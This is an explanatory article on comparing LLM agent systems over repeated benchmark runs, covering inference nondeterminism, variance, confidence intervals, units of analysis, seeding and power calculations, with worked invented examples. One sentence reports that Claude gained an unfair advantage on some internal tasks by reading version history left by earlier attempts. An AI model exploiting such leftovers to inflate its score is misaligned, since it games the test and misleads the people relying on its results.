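# Comparing LLM agent systems over repeated runs: ANOVA, corrected pairwise tests and effect sizes

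## Why repeated runs differ, and the statistics needed to compare them

An agent system joins a large language model (LLM) to tools and control code so that it can work on a problem in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a method for checking the answers. A system can attempt the same problem twice, take different routes and succeed only once. Its benchmark score is therefore one of a range of scores it could have produced, and a gap between two systems' scores may reflect a better system or chance. Experimenters in other fields have long faced the same difficulty, and their standard tools apply here too. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests several systems together, t-tests compare them in pairs, and effect sizes express how large the differences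 are.

A *system* here means one complete configuration of model, prompts, tools, control code and settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats "an agent" as the model and its control code working together. A *task* is one problem in the benchmark. A *run* is one full pass of a system over all the tasks, and the *run score* is the number or share of tasks solved. Anthropic calls one attempt at one task a "trial", but some benchmark papers call that a "run", so "five runs" in a published table can mean five passes over the whole benchmark or five attempts at a single task.

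### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

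In practice, a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

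The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. A busy server and a quiet one can therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same request. This usually doesn't change the output, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one hardware configuration, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% under another. The software chose a different word under each configuration, and the two answers diverged from there.

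Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, saying that the same batch gives the same bits every time and that the variation comes from changes in the batch. The practical result is much the same for somebody testing an agent on a shared server, since other customers' requests determine the batch.

The effect on scores can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage points. The variation disappeared when they computed in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision. This was an extreme case, with long chains of reasoning and few problems. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and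 colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in which changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Engineers can suppress this source of variation, but doing so slows inference. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, both offer deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues found that these modes take 1.59 to 10.3 times as long per output token as standard inference, while their own method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The modes are also not always deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four deterministic configurations of the two programs. On a Llama model, three gave bit-identical results in every test, but on a Gemma model all four showed mismatches in every kind of test. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Even when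 a score is repeatable, it doesn't show what the system would have done after a trivial change in its input.

Agent runs can also differ because agents act on an environment, unlike models in a plain question-and-answer test. Anthropic reports that leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory can carry over from one attempt to the next, and that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, moved every task to a flat eight-hour limit in version 4.0 after timeouts had added noise to the scores. It also repaired 19 tasks that were flaky or badly specified. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) restores its 23 business applications to a saved state before every task and locks all software versions. These measures remove noise from the environment but don't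 change the model's own randomness.

The grader may also vary between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks graded by a second language model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the grading model, which writes a new list of key points for each task in every run. By contrast, in *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, 60.5% of the variance over five runs came from formal checks of whether the agent had reached a correct final state, and judges' scores contributed much less.

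### How much agent scores vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation. The study used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults from public Python projects, where automated tests decide whether the agent has fixed the fault. It tested twelve systems, combining three models, two scaffolds (the paper's word for the control code) and two temperatures (0 and each model's usual setting). Each system ran ten times over the 500 tasks, giving 120 runs and 60,000 trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at one task.

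Each system's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With the simpler scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. A developer who ran a system once before a change and once after it could see a three-point gain even if the change had no effect.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature: mean ± standard deviation | Temperature 0: mean ± standard deviation |
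|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so the apparent increases may mean little, but six pairs without one decrease are hard to reconcile with the idea that temperature 0 makes agents repeatable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so using it to get more consistent measurements can mean measuring a different and worse system. In the two Devstral-2 rows, the same model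 solved nearly twice as many tasks with one scaffold as with the other, which is why the definition of a system should include the control code.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two attempts at the same task first differ. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so greedy selection only delays the split. The differences then compound, because the model conditions each new token on all the preceding text, including the output of its tool calls.

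One task from the web framework Django was to add a method to the `Paginator` class. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched inside a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

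Such flips can be related mathematically to the spread of run scores. If a system solves a task with probability p, its result on that task, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a task the system solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, the variance of the number solved is the sum of these terms. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks out of 500. This is a variance of about 56, as much as 225 tasks would produce if the system solved each half the time. Run-to-run variance therefore depends on how many tasks a system solves only some of the time, and a system that reliably solves almost everything can vary less than these models, which solved between 16% and 64%.

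Counts of unstable tasks are consistent with this. In *AgentLens*, 16 of 32 test points changed between pass and fail over five runs, while 15 always passed and one always failed. The share was lower in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), where models operate particle physics software. Over five repeats with ten models, the outcome changed in 49 of 280 combinations of model and task. The standard deviation of the run scores averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes this as little variation, but it equals about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues regard as substantial. Both judgements can hold because the runs were stable enough to detect the large effect of interface design that the study needed to detect but, by the paper's own account, not to rank models that differed by one or two tasks.

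Scores on other benchmarks vary more. *Business Arena* (2026) scores agents by the wealth they accumulate in a marketplace, and 35.2% of the variation in its scores was between repeated runs of the same model. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimisation, the leading model's score went from 32.7% to 40.2% over three rounds. It came first every time, but the order of lower-ranked models changed. Grok 4.6 beat GLM-5.3-Flash in the first two rounds and lost to it by four points in the third.

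Published comparisons seldom allow for any of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". That category would include a paper that only reported an error bar, so at most 16.0% ran a statistical test, though later writers sometimes cite the figure as the exact share. Most of the repeated-run studies described here are newer than the reviewed papers, so practice may have improved since.

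### Three invented systems

An invented data set makes the statistics concrete. Three systems, A, B and C, each make ten runs over the same 100 tasks. The run scores, in tasks solved and sorted from low to high, are:

| System | Ten run scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52 | 50 | 1.33 |
| B | 49, 50, 51, 52, 52, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55 | 52 | 3.11 |
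| C | 47, 50, 52, 53, 54, 54, 55, 56, 58, 61 | 54 | 15.56 |

On average C is best and A is worst. If each team had made only one run, and those runs happened to be A's 52, B's 51 and C's 50, the published ranking would be A, B, C, the reverse of the order of the means. A complete reversal is rare, occurring in 12 of the 1,000 ways to pick one run from each system. Milder errors are common, since only 471 of the 1,000 picks rank the systems C, B, A without a tie. In 350 of the 1,000, C ties for first or is beaten. When one run of B is compared with one run of C, B is ahead a quarter of the time.

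The **mean** is the sum of the run scores divided by the number of runs. For system A, it is 500 / 10 = 50. The mean estimates the system's expected score, which is the average its scores would approach as the number of runs on these tasks increased.

The **variance** measures how far the run scores scatter around the mean. It is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the mean, divided by the number of runs minus one. For A, the squared differences add up to 12, so the variance is 12 / 9 = 1.33. The divisor is 9 because the scores lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the unknown expected score, so dividing by 10 would underestimate the variance on average.

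The **standard deviation** is the square root of the variance, so it has the same unit as the scores. It is 1.15 tasks for A, 1.76 for B and 3.94 for C. It is better for comparing studies than the gap between the best and worst runs, because that gap tends to widen with more runs.

The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while the **standard error** estimates how much the mean of ten runs would vary if somebody repeated the whole set. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for C it is 3.94 / √10 = 1.25, compared with 0.37 for A and 0.56 for B. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error.

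A **confidence interval** uses the standard error to give a range for the expected score. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, captures the expected score about 95% of the time. With many runs, the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With ten runs, the multiplier rises to 2.26 to allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation, assuming that run scores roughly follow a bell curve. The intervals are 49.2 to 50.8 for A, 50.7 to 53.3 for B and 51.2 to 56.8 for C.

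Error bars in charts of AI results are often narrower than a 95% interval. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that many extend only one standard error each way, or about 68% confidence, while readers tend to treat the range as nearly certain. For C, such a bar would run from 52.8 to 55.2, less than half the width of the 95% interval.

A test for a difference starts from a **null hypothesis**, usually that there is no difference. For two systems, this means that their expected scores are equal. The **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

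*CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes a comparison in which the null hypothesis was true by construction. The system uses several LLM agents in sequence to search for rare-disease diagnoses. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the diagnoses have been ranked and so cannot affect the ranking, and reran the system on 624 patients. Without one of these agents, accuracy rose by 2.4 points (p = 0.063), entirely because the ranking agent had drawn new random samples. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 6 comparisons out of 100. The p-value does not mean that the null hypothesis had a 6.3% chance of being true, since here it was certainly true.

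Two means can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap a little, as Arawjo notes, so comparing intervals by eye can seem to contradict the p-value. The intervals for A and B overlap between 50.7 and 50.8. For both systems to have the same true mean within that overlap, A's measured mean would have to be too low and B's too high at the same time, and each of those errors is unlikely on its own. The test of whether A and B differ uses the two-task difference between their means and the standard error of that difference.

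## Deciding the question, the unit of analysis and the conditions of the runs

The right standard error for comparing systems A and B depends on the claim. "B solves more of these 100 tasks than A" and "B is better than A at tasks like these" need different evidence, and the same twenty runs can support one without being enough to support the other. The evaluator has to choose which claim to test before running the systems, because the choice affects whether to add more runs or more tasks, and what counts as one observation in the test.

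### These tasks, or tasks like these

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally separate the two claims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's expected score on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score on the wider population of similar tasks that the benchmark samples.

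Two systems can differ on benchmark accuracy without differing detectably on generalized accuracy. Suppose one system solves the same 50 of 100 tasks in every run, and another always solves those 50 and two more. The second system has the higher benchmark accuracy, and more runs would not change that. The evidence of a difference in generalized accuracy is much weaker, because the systems disagree on only two tasks. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either system, both would favour the same one half the time. Another 100 tasks of the same kind might include none that separate the systems, or a few that favour the one now behind.

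The invented system A solves half of the 100 tasks on average, with a run variance of only 1.33. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, a system with an even chance on every task would have a variance of 25, so A must solve or fail most tasks consistently. Ten runs therefore give a precise estimate of its benchmark accuracy, with a standard error of 0.37 tasks and a 95% interval from 49.2 to 50.8. For generalized accuracy, the observations are the 100 tasks, and A's success rate on nearly all of them is close to 0 or 1. The standard deviation across tasks is about 0.49, so the standard error is 0.49 / √100 = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. Ten more runs would hardly narrow this interval, but using four times as many tasks would halve it.

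NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes the same pattern in real data from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. For a single run of A, the standard error is 5.0 points by this formula, although A's run scores have a standard deviation of only 1.15. An evaluator who used the formula for a claim about these 100 tasks could miss a real difference.

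Rankings can also depend on the sample of tasks. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they extracted the structure of the same prompt over repeated runs. Sarkar then resampled the prompts with replacement, keeping all the results for each prompt together. The two worst models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of the resampled sets, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The top two kept theirs in only 68% each, so the published order reliably identified the worst model but not the best.

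A developer who wants to know whether a code change broke something usually needs benchmark accuracy. A company choosing a system for its own work needs generalized accuracy and tasks that resemble that work. The calculation for generalized accuracy treats the tasks as a random sample from a wider population. Benchmark builders seldom choose tasks that way, so the interval accounts for random variation in which tasks were selected, but not for bias in how the builders selected them.

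### What counts as one observation

The *unit of analysis* is what counts as one independent observation in a test. It is normally the run for a claim about benchmark accuracy and the task for a claim about generalized accuracy. Treating dependent observations as independent, such as counting 190 blood pressure readings from one patient as readings from 190 patients, is called *pseudoreplication*. It usually makes results look far more certain than they are.

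Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran into almost exactly this problem in *Expressing Social Emotions*. They gave six language models a survey that 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile had answered. It asked how strongly, from 1 to 6, a person would express emotions such as pride or guilt in four everyday situations. They told each model to answer as a person from one of the three countries, sent every prompt 190 times, and treated each repetition as one participant.

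The answers hardly varied between repetitions, and for some combinations of emotion and situation every repetition gave the same rating. ANOVA's F statistic divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, so it grows without limit as the repeated answers become identical. For the GPT model, the largest F was 167,746, and the F for differences between countries was 4,690. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation of only about 0.22 points on the six-point scale. These values show that the model's ratings changed with the prompt, but they can't show how 190 different people would answer, because the study had no such people.

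Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the number 190 through a stability check. They raised the number of repetitions until random subsets of answers to one prompt no longer differed significantly, then averaged the result across models and countries. This established how many answers are needed to describe a model's output, not how many participants those answers represent. The researchers noticed the inflated F values, described the repetitions as repeated measures, and replaced ANOVA with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. That test is better suited to ratings that barely vary, but it also assumes independent observations, so the repetitions still cannot be counted as separate participants.

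Repetitions can still support a narrower claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers in fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, even though they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. A researcher can therefore use 190 repetitions to learn how one model answers one prompt. Similarly, ten runs of A are ten observations of how A scores on these 100 tasks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as runs or distinct prompts, rather than on the raw number of responses.

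The opposite mistake is to treat one output as representative of everything the model might have produced. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were fixed. With one output per prompt, an analyst can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of random sampling, and may attribute both to the prompt.

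The single attempt is the wrong unit of analysis for both questions. Ten runs of A over 100 tasks make 1,000 attempts, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. That is more than four times the correct value for A's benchmark accuracy (0.37 points) and about a third of the correct value for its generalized accuracy (4.9 points).

### Testing by task and by run

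An evaluator with several runs of each system can test at both levels. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* for an agent protocol that makes a model check each candidate answer against the evidence. The benchmark has 300 cases from Traditional Chinese Medicine, and they used the 200 that come with correct answers. Each case has separate multiple-choice questions about the patient's syndrome and its pathogenesis (how the illness developed). They ran most configurations three times with the protocol and three times without it.

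For the test by case, Liu and colleagues averaged each case's score over the three runs and compared the 200 pairs of averages. For the test by run, they compared three run means with three run means. Some of the results were:

| Model and question | Change with the protocol | p by case (n = 200) | p by run (n = 3 per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, syndrome | −0.087 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0009 |
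| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, syndrome | +0.267 | 6.1 × 10⁻²² | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pathogenesis | +0.271 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.067 |
| Kimi K3, syndrome | +0.080 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3, pathogenesis | −0.032 | 0.031 | 0.32 |

The Kimi K3 syndrome result looks overwhelming when the unit of analysis is the case, but unremarkable when it is the run. Without the protocol, the three run means averaged 0.496 and ranged from 0.245 to 0.636, so the third was about 0.61. With the protocol, the average was 0.576 and the runs barely varied. Two of the three runs without the protocol therefore beat the protocol's average, and one very bad run produced the whole apparent gain. Averaging each case's scores over the runs spread the effect of that bad run across many of the 200 cases, which made the protocol's advantage look consistent.

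Sampling variation can't explain a run that bad. A case score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the mean of 200 independent cases would have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 / √200 = 0.035. The observed standard deviation of the run means was 0.218, six times as large. Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to the model's required temperature of 1.0, but sampling each case independently at that temperature could not shift a run's mean so far. Something must have affected many cases in the run together, such as a change on the server or in the configuration.

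When no such run-wide shift occurs, a test on task averages already includes the randomness of individual attempts, because that randomness adds to the spread between tasks. When one does occur, this test understates the uncertainty about new runs. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the K3 gain as case-level evidence only. They also warn that three runs per side give a weak test, so a p-value of 0.59 is not evidence that the protocol had no effect. After their first K3 run, the gain on pathogenesis appeared to be 158%, but after three runs it had become a small loss.

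### Conducting the runs

In January 2026 NIST also released AI 800-2, a draft guideline for benchmark evaluations. It covers both language models and agent systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together, the model's random sampling and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also warns that prompt format and task conditions can cause random or systematic variation that the analysis does not account for. The draft treats the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement instead, and used five runs per task in their own study of agents.

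Most of the rules for conducting runs exist because random and systematic variation affect a comparison differently. Random variation increases the standard error, so the test accounts for it, whereas systematic variation favours one system and looks the same as a real advantage in any later test.

**Tasks and budgets.** Every system should attempt the same tasks, with the same grader and the same limits on tokens, time and tool calls. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 8,192 tokens per case when it worked alone and 32,768 when it used the protocol. Working alone, it gave no usable answer to 61.5% of the syndrome cases, which therefore scored zero. On the 43 cases that it always finished alone, the protocol lowered its score from 0.866 to 0.781, so the overall gain came entirely from cases that it had failed to finish at least once when working alone. Liu and colleagues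 had not saved token counts, so they used elapsed time to identify cases in which the protocol had stayed within the smaller budget. The gain persisted in those cases, which suggests that the extra tokens were not the only cause, but the strictest version of this check covered only 17 syndrome cases. Equal limits and saved token counts would have made the check unnecessary. If a larger budget is part of a system's design, the evaluator should report cost beside the score.

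Equal treatment does not always require identical prompts. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. The guidance does not cover agent evaluations but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It recommends identical scoring in every comparison but allows prompts suited to each model when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators should then tune the prompts on separate tasks and keep the final test set unseen, because otherwise the system that received more tuning has an advantage on the test.

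The evaluator should fix the model version, provider, prompts, tools and control code for the whole experiment, and record them with every run. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different numerical precision or context length. A provider can also change the model behind a fixed name. On 19 September 2026, the address that Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-V4-Flash began to serve a newer model without notice. They could exclude the affected runs because the model name returned with each response had changed, but they could no longer repeat their baseline with a larger budget. The same service had already changed its behaviour between August and September, when an instruction that had shortened the model's reasoning began to lengthen it.

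**Order.** Running A ten times, then B, then C lets any such change bias the comparison. Suppose an update halfway through the thirty runs adds two tasks to every later score. All of C's runs would benefit, along with half of B's and none of A's, so C would gain a false advantage of two tasks over A. To avoid this, the evaluator can interleave the runs in ten blocks, each containing one run of every system in random order. The update then adds about one task to every system's mean and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. It still raises the run-to-run variance, from 1.33 to about 2.4 for A, but the evaluator can remove much of that increase by comparing systems within each block. Spreading the blocks over several days also supports a broader claim, because ten runs in one afternoon share that afternoon's server conditions.

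Each run should start from the same clean copy of the environment, without the files, memory and version history left by earlier attempts. Caching is a particular danger because software that returns a saved answer to a repeated request will make the runs identical and the variance meaninglessly small. Sarkar disabled caching for this reason. If an agent is meant to learn from one task to the next, the evaluator should let it keep its memory within a run and erase that memory between runs, which makes the whole run the only safe unit of analysis.

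**Crashes and timeouts.** Researchers should set the rules for failed attempts before they have results. A reasonable rule counts an attempt as a failure when the system loops, exceeds its budget or returns unusable output, and repeats the attempt when the provider or the test machine breaks down. The rule should limit the number of repeats, and the report should give the count for each system. Retries can change what the score measures. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation with language models as participants, the software resends a prompt up to twice when the response has an invalid format. In an agent benchmark, the same rule would give extra chances to systems that make formatting errors.

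Decisions made after the runs can badly distort a small data set. If an evaluator discarded A's lowest run, 48, because the server had "seemed slow", A's mean would rise only from 50 to 50.2, but its variance would fall from 1.33 to 0.94, making A look both better and more consistent.

**Scoring.** A language model that grades the output adds noise to the scores. The evaluator can measure this noise by having the model grade the same saved output several times, and can reduce it by averaging the grades. Averaging five independent grades cuts the variance from this noise to a fifth, but ten runs graded five times still count as only ten observations. Grading all the output after the last run, in random order and without system names, helps ensure that any change in the grader affects every system alike. Averaging does not correct a grader that is consistently wrong, so the International Network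 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking a sample of the grades against human judgements.

The same guidance considers it best practice for evaluators to preregister, which means agreeing on the research approach and objectives before collecting data. The plan for comparing agents should state the claim, the unit of analysis, the number of runs, the rules for exclusions and the main comparison. Short trial runs help find bugs, but the evaluator should label them as trials and keep them out of the final data.

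### Why a shared seed does not pair two systems

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Some evaluators therefore give run 1 of A and run 1 of B the same seed and treat them as a matched pair. Pairing helps only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together, because the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance.

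Shared randomness can produce that covariance in simpler tests. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models the same random numbers at each token and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Their method relies on the models sharing a vocabulary and on a sampling procedure that would still choose the same token if that token became more probable. Their proofs cover single-token answers. The researchers expect the greatest benefit for similar models, such as two versions of one model with different numerical precision.

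Agent systems rarely meet these conditions. Different prompts or models soon produce different tokens, and the same random number then affects unrelated decisions, so one system may be choosing a file to open while the other is writing a test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even two attempts by the same system usually diverged within the first few dozen tokens. On a shared server, the batch effects described earlier can change the output even when the seed is fixed.

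Pairing unrelated runs can make a difference look more certain than it is. The data table for the invented systems lists each system's scores from low to high. An analyst who paired the scores by their position in the table would find that B beat A by one to three tasks every time, with a standard error of 0.21 for the mean difference. The correct standard error for independent runs is 0.67. Sorting alone would make the two-task gap appear to be 9.5 standard errors wide instead of 3.0.

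Researchers can pair runs by seed when the seed controls the environment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses seeds 42 to 51 in each condition, so runs with the same seed face the same random incidents, noise and market changes. A benchmark with simulated customers could do the same by sending every system the same customers with the same requests. The seed then identifies a shared scenario, although each model's output remains random.

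Evaluators should also give each attempt at each task its own seed, where the software allows it, rather than share one among the tasks in a run. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable dependence between questions in twelve sets of repeated runs where every answer had its own seed. When all the questions in a run shared a seed, some tended to be right or wrong together. Using the same worked examples in every prompt of a run, and changing them between runs, had a similar effect.

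### Matching the claim to the test

The table lists the usual unit of analysis and test for each combination of claim and design. A mixed model is a regression that estimates variation between tasks and between runs at the same time.

| Claim | Design | Unit of analysis | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several systems do not all have the same expected score on these tasks | Each system makes independent runs over the whole benchmark | Run | One-way ANOVA on run scores |
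| Two systems have different expected scores on these tasks | Each system makes independent runs over the whole benchmark | Run | Welch's t-test on run scores, corrected if there are several pairs |
| Two systems have different expected scores on these tasks, although conditions drifted | Interleaved blocks with one run of each system | Block | Paired test on the difference within each block |
| Two systems differ on tasks like these | Both attempt the same sample of tasks, with scores averaged over runs | Task | Paired test on the difference for each task |
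| Two systems differ on tasks like these, and the tasks come in families, such as several from one code repository | Both attempt every task in a sample of families | Family | Paired test on family averages |
| Two systems differ on tasks like these and would differ again in new runs, despite run-wide shifts | Both make many runs over many tasks | Task and run | Mixed model, or separate tests by task and by run |
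| Two systems perform differently in a simulated environment | Both face the same scenarios, each fixed by an environment seed | Scenario | Paired test on the difference for each scenario |

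## How many runs to make

Ten runs of each system are enough to detect a two-task difference between A and B most of the time, but not between B and C, because C's scores vary much more. An evaluator can calculate the number of runs needed in advance from the run-to-run variance, the smallest difference that matters and the acceptable risk of error.

### Power and the difference worth detecting

The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the probability that a test reports a difference between two systems that have the same expected score. *Statistical power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means the test would miss a difference of that size one time in five.

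Power is always calculated for a particular difference. Ten runs each of B and C would detect a true difference of five tasks more than nine times in ten, but a difference of two tasks only about three times in ten. *Sample Size Justification* therefore advises researchers to start with the smallest effect that interests them. For an agent, this is the smallest gain that would change a decision. If C costs more to operate than B, a team might switch only for a gain of at least two tasks in 100, so it would plan enough runs to detect a difference of that size.

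### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose two systems each make n runs, and their run scores have variances σ₁² and σ₂². The standard error of the difference between their mean scores is √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n).

With many runs, a difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is Δ, the observed difference will fall above Δ half the time and below it half the time. A Δ of exactly 1.96 standard errors would therefore give only 50% power. For 80% power, Δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed value falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. Δ must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors, and solving for n gives:

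n = (z for the significance level + z for the power)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

Here the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. If both systems have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the difference worth detecting is 2 points, n = 7.85 × (2.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 8.8, or 9 runs per system. An evaluator comparing three pairs of systems might divide the 5% threshold by three to limit the overall risk of a false positive. The first z value then rises to 2.39, and n rises to 12 runs per system.

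For A and B, the variances add up to 4.44, so detecting a difference of two tasks again takes 9 runs of each system. For B and C, they add up to 18.67, which requires 37 runs of each at the uncorrected 5% level. Most of that variance comes from C, so giving C more runs is more efficient. About 20 runs of B and 45 of C would provide the same power with a total of 65 runs instead of 74, although the evaluator could no longer use blocks containing one run of each system.

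The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of one task instead of two takes four times as many runs. Higher power also takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that raising the power from 80% to 95% in the 2-point example increases the runs needed per system from 9 to 15.

The variances are usually the weakest part of the calculation, because they come from a few earlier runs. C's ten runs give a standard deviation of 3.94, but its 95% confidence interval is 2.7 to 7.2 if the scores are normally distributed. Over that range, the required number of runs goes from 21 to 108, even if B's variance is exactly right. A pilot of three runs gives a far less precise estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times that estimate. It is safer to plan with a standard deviation near the upper end of what similar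 systems have shown.

### The required-runs table and its limits

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their SWE-Bench-Verified experiments. Each cell below gives the number of runs each system needs for 80% power at significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, in that order.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | Standard deviation 1.5 points | Standard deviation 1.8 points |
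|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 / 12 / 17 | 36 / 53 / 77 | 51 / 76 / 111 |
| 2 points | 2 / 3 / 5 | 9 / 14 / 20 | 13 / 19 / 28 |
| 5 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 5 |
| 10 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 |

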